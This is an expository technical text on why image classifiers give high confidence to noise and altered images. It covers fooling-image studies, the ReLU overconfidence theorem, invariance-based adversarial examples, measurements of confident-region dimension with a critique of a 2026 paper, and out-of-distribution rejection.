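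Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier can be confident about inputs far from any training example because it learns boundaries that divide the whole input space among the classes. The region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that the training examples occupy, and an input deep inside that region can get high confidence.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on newer networks and found that the low figure for pixel-by-pixel changes came mostly from stopping early. With 50,000 queries per class instead of 8,000, AlexNet's median confidence rose from 25.89% to 99.91%. The paper also tried a much simpler search, which starts from a black image, repeatedly sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random number, and keeps each change only if confidence in the target class rises. The table gives median confidence after 50,000 queries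 per class. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Static, evolved pixel by pixel | Black image with a few changed pixels | Share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

About 630 coloured dots on a black square were enough for ResNet-50 to classify the image confidently. The vision transformer was the easiest to fool, with images that it classified confidently for all 1,000 classes, so newer designs have not removed the problem.

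### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input, a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 100% as the input is multiplied by a larger and larger number. High confidence far from the training data is therefore unavoidable for these networks if inputs can be arbitrarily large.

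The response surface consists of a finite number of flat facets. Each facet covers a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. A ray from the origin therefore can't leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must end up in one that it never leaves. From there on, every logit changes along the ray at a constant rate, and the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by an ever-growing margin.

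Suppose the logits for two classes in that last region are 2α + 1 and α + 5. The second class leads by 3 at α = 1, the classes tie at α = 4, and the first class leads by 10 at α = 14, which gives it a confidence of 99.995%. The proof fails only if two logits have the same slopes in the last region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable for a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the confidence still approaches 100% at larger α.

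Radial basis function networks, such as the one in the 2014 experiments, instead become less confident far from all their stored examples. Every logit approaches zero there, so a ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 10%. This is why the 2014 network made its mistakes with so little confidence.

Pixel values can't grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. For their CIFAR-10 network, the median factor was 8.1. They then lowered every value above the maximum pixel value to that maximum, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting valid images. After multiplication by 8.1, about 88% of uniformly random values exceed the maximum, so these images are mostly white with scattered darker specks.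 The experiment shows that the corners of the valid range can already be "far away" in the theorem's sense.

### Confidence that stays high while the picture changes

The toy classifier with weights (1, 5) and examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also has a different fault. It gives the point (−1, 0.4) a margin of 1, the same as the first class's example at (1, 0), although the point is right beside the other class's example at (−1, 0). The point is an ordinary adversarial example for (−1, 0), but it also shows that an input can move a long way from (1, 0), across to the other class, without changing the margin.

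*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true class changes but the network's output does not. To find such images exactly, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a network that loses no information and can therefore be run backwards. It turns the 150,528 input numbers of an ImageNet image into 1,000 logits and 149,528 leftover numbers, which play no part in the classification. They combined the logits of one image with the leftover numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but produced the same 1,000 logits as the first.

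This network had an error rate of 29.5%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues got similar results on a standard ResNet-152 by using gradients to match its logits. They attributed these results to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the remaining evidence. A network that recognises a dog by its fur can therefore ignore the head.

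Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for paths between unlike photographs, such as a goose and a Scottish terrier, along which the classifier stays confident in the first label. At each step, their method computes the change that would lead straight to the terrier and removes the part that lies along the gradient of the confidence in "goose". The remaining change follows a contour line, so it barely affects that confidence. A small step that raises the confidence then makes up for any loss caused by curvature. The method stops if the confidence falls too far.

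With a standard ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by only about 2 brightness steps out of 255 on average. They looked like terriers to a person, but the network was almost certain they were geese. Its confidence stayed high along the straight line from the goose to the final image, averaging 96% over about 1,000 source photographs with five targets each. By contrast, when an ordinary targeted attack alters a terrier until the network calls it a goose, confidence in "goose" drops to almost zero partway along the straight line to a real goose. Fawzi and colleagues had found in 2017 that regions with the same label are connected, but by paths that could bend.

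Such paths exist partly because the input space has so many directions. Inside one facet of a ReLU network, a class's logit changes only along its gradient. A straight path through n facets has at most n different gradients, so at least 150,528 − n directions are perpendicular to all of them and leave the logit unchanged along the whole path. The confident region around a photograph can therefore be very large even if it is narrow in a few directions.

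Adversarial training does not reliably fix this fault. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence across triangles whose corners were a photograph and two of the images they had found for it. In a standard ResNet-50, 51% of the points had a confidence within 0.1 of the photograph's. In an adversarially trained one, the share was 79%, so its confident regions were wider, even far outside the perturbation budget used in training. For a small vision transformer, the share was 67% after standard training and 43% after adversarial training.

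A network can be too stable within its perturbation budget, keeping its answer when the correct answer changes. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained to resist ℓp changes were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a later case, an MNIST network with 87% provable accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. When changes within that budget turned digits into other digits, the network kept its old answers, and its agreement with people fell to 60%.

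### Measuring the size of a confident region

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, published in March 2026 by Alessandro Salvatore, Stanislav Fort and Surya Ganguli, proposes a single cause for much of this. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of valid images that the network assigns to that class with confidence above 0.9, which is a confident region in the sense used here. To sample the manifold, the researchers start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient uphill, returning pixel values to the valid range after each step. They stop when the confidence passes 0.9, and repeat the process up to a million times. They then estimate the dimension of the set of samples in two ways.

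The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the samples vary along them):

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is 100 if the samples vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if nearly all the variance is in one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates a region's dimension, d, by dividing each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. Half of these ratios should exceed 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for d = 20 and only 1.0014 for d = 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so for high-dimensional regions the method gives only a lower limit on d.

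| Images sampled | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident region, standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident region, most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

By the first measure, the standard network's region extends in nearly all of the 3,072 directions. The researchers call this "exponential misalignment", because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. In their account, a region that fills almost the whole space must pass close to every image, so a small change can move any photograph into any wrong class.

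The same pattern appears in CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a caption. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against general captions such as "a photo of a bedroom". Images sampled to score at least 0.6 against such captions had a participation ratio of over 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The region of images scoring at least 0.6 was just as large for a control caption of random letters, although no photograph matches that caption.

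If the account is right, more robust networks should have smaller confident regions that lie farther from a random point. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, none of which had been trained to shrink these regions. As robust accuracy rose, the dimension of the regions fell and their distance from random noise grew. The same trends appeared on ImageNet.

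Samples from a network with 43.21% robust accuracy looked like noise, and every class still had a participation ratio above 1,390. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, a few samples were recognisable animals. These came from the classes with the smallest regions, which were deer, dog and horse, with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

### Do the samples keep the dimension of the noise?

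Strictly speaking, every confident region has the full dimension of the input space, however robust the network. Confidence changes continuously, so an image with a confidence of 0.95 is surrounded by a small ball, extending in all 3,072 dimensions, where confidence stays above 0.9. The figures of 3,060 and 250 therefore describe how widely the samples scatter, which depends on the search as well as the region.

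For standard networks, the search hardly moves the images. The squared distance from the starting noise to the confident region is close to zero, so each sample is still nearly the noise image it began as. Noise scatters equally in all directions, and for N samples of it in D dimensions the expected participation ratio is about

D / (1 + D/N)

With D = 3,072 and a million samples, the formula gives 3,063, so unmodified noise would score almost exactly the same as the standard network's region. On ImageNet, the formula gives about 131,000, and the paper reports more than 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50. The samples from standard networks also have a flat frequency spectrum, like white noise.

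The result for the gibberish caption fits this reading too, since a search that leaves most of the noise in place would give similar figures for any target. The finding is still not trivial, because a network that becomes 90% confident in any chosen class after a tiny change to almost any noise image has confident inputs throughout the noise. But thin spikes of confidence near each noise image would give the same participation ratio as one large solid region.

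Robust networks need much larger changes. The squared distance reaches about 600 for the smallest regions, more than the 512 expected between two random images, so most of the original noise is gone by the end. The lower dimension may therefore partly reflect that robust networks' outputs are harder to change, which robust accuracy already measures. The fixed threshold of 0.9 also complicates the comparison, because it excludes most real images from robust networks' regions. These networks typically give correctly classified photographs a confidence of only 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give photographs 95% or more.

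In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) showed that the kind of image a search finds depends heavily on the search method. When they adjusted an image's pixels directly to match a caption in CLIP, they got noise. When they built the image as a sum of layers, from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the image and adding noise, they got recognisable volcanoes and street scenes. Both kinds of image match the caption well in the same model, so samples from one kind of search can't show what a region of the input space mostly contains.

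The strongest evidence that confident regions are very large comes from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022). The study searched random flat slices of the input space, each passing through a training photograph of another class, for points with high confidence in the target class. In a three-dimensional room, a random line usually misses another line, but a random plane hits it. Similarly, CIFAR-10's input space has 3,072 dimensions, so if slices of k dimensions are just large enough to reach a region, the region's effective dimension is 3,072 − k. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this was more than 3,000 for every class.

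But the trend was the opposite. Wider networks, networks trained on more images, and networks that coped better with random noise and blur all had regions of higher dimension. Averaging several networks was the only improvement that lowered the dimension. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2022 comparison concerned random corruption and not attacks, and a slice measures how wide a region looks from a starting point. Still, a large region can't be harmful in itself, because a wide region for the correct class keeps an image safe.

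(The 2022 paper also gives a participation ratio of 260 for CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, which would put the most robust networks level with real images. That figure can't be right, because the same paper finds that about 98 directions hold 90% of the variance, and this limits the ratio to about 121.)

The toy classifiers show the gap in the 2026 argument. With weights (1, 0) or (1, 5), the inputs with confidence above 0.9 fill a half-plane, so both confident regions have the same dimension and the same infinite area. But the decision boundary is 1 from the examples with the first weights and 0.20 with the second, so vulnerability depends on how a confident region lies relative to the images.

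Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model to support the inference from the region's dimension to its distance from an image. In the model, the region is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As its dimension grows from low to full, its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, four times the largest change that the usual budget of 8/255 allows. The model therefore explains why the region gets closer as its dimension grows, but not why real attacks can reach it with such small changes.

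A researcher could distinguish between these readings by running the same search on one fixed network from uniform noise, smooth noise and photographs of other classes. If the samples' dimension varied with that of the starting images, the result would reflect the choice of starting images. The paper did start searches from photographs, but for those it reports only the distance to the confident region, which was slightly shorter than from noise. A stricter test would keep moving each sample along the contours of the confident region, as Balasubramanian and colleagues did, until its position no longer depended on where it began, and only then measure the dimension.

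To test whether large high-confidence regions make a network vulnerable to attack, one could train a network normally while also lowering its confidence on noise, which should shrink those regions, and see whether its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises. One could also train an adversarially trained network to be confident on noise. If its robust accuracy did not fall, the small size of its original regions would be a side effect of robustness.

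### Rejecting strange inputs

A system should decline to answer when it is given an unfamiliar input, such as the wrong kind of image for a medical scanner. The simplest rule is to reject any input for which the network's highest confidence is low. This rule fails when the network is confident over large regions of the input space, because unfamiliar inputs can fall in those regions.

Adding a class for fooling images gives inconsistent protection. Nguyen and colleagues retrained an MNIST network 15 times on its latest fooling images, and each time the search found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, drawn by the same kind of pattern-making network, into the new class, so it had largely learned to detect a drawing style.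 Gupta and colleagues found that retraining a ResNet-50 reduced its median confidence on evolved static from 79.51% to 2.60%. The retrained network's median confidence was 99.72% against the search that starts from a black image, which used three times as many queries.

Hein and colleagues adapted adversarial training. They added noise images to the training set, used PGD to find the image within ℓ∞ distance 0.3 of each one on which the network was most confident, and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes on that image. The table gives the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted on CIFAR-10 when they set the rejection threshold to accept 95% of genuine test images.

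| Strange input | Standard training | Noise added to training | Attacked noise added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Noise attacked to raise confidence | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs attacked with PGD | 100% | 100% | 59.0% |

Training on attacked noise lowered confidence far more reliably than training on plain noise, and it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. It hardly helped with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's but show other objects. Low confidence on noise therefore doesn't show that a network will reject unfamiliar photographs, and a test with plain noise is weak evidence that it will reject noise an attacker has searched for.

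The training also did not remove the confident regions farther out. Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling test on a network trained with adversarially perturbed noise to read house numbers, and 50.2% of the scaled noise images still got a confidence above 95% after being clipped to valid pixel values.
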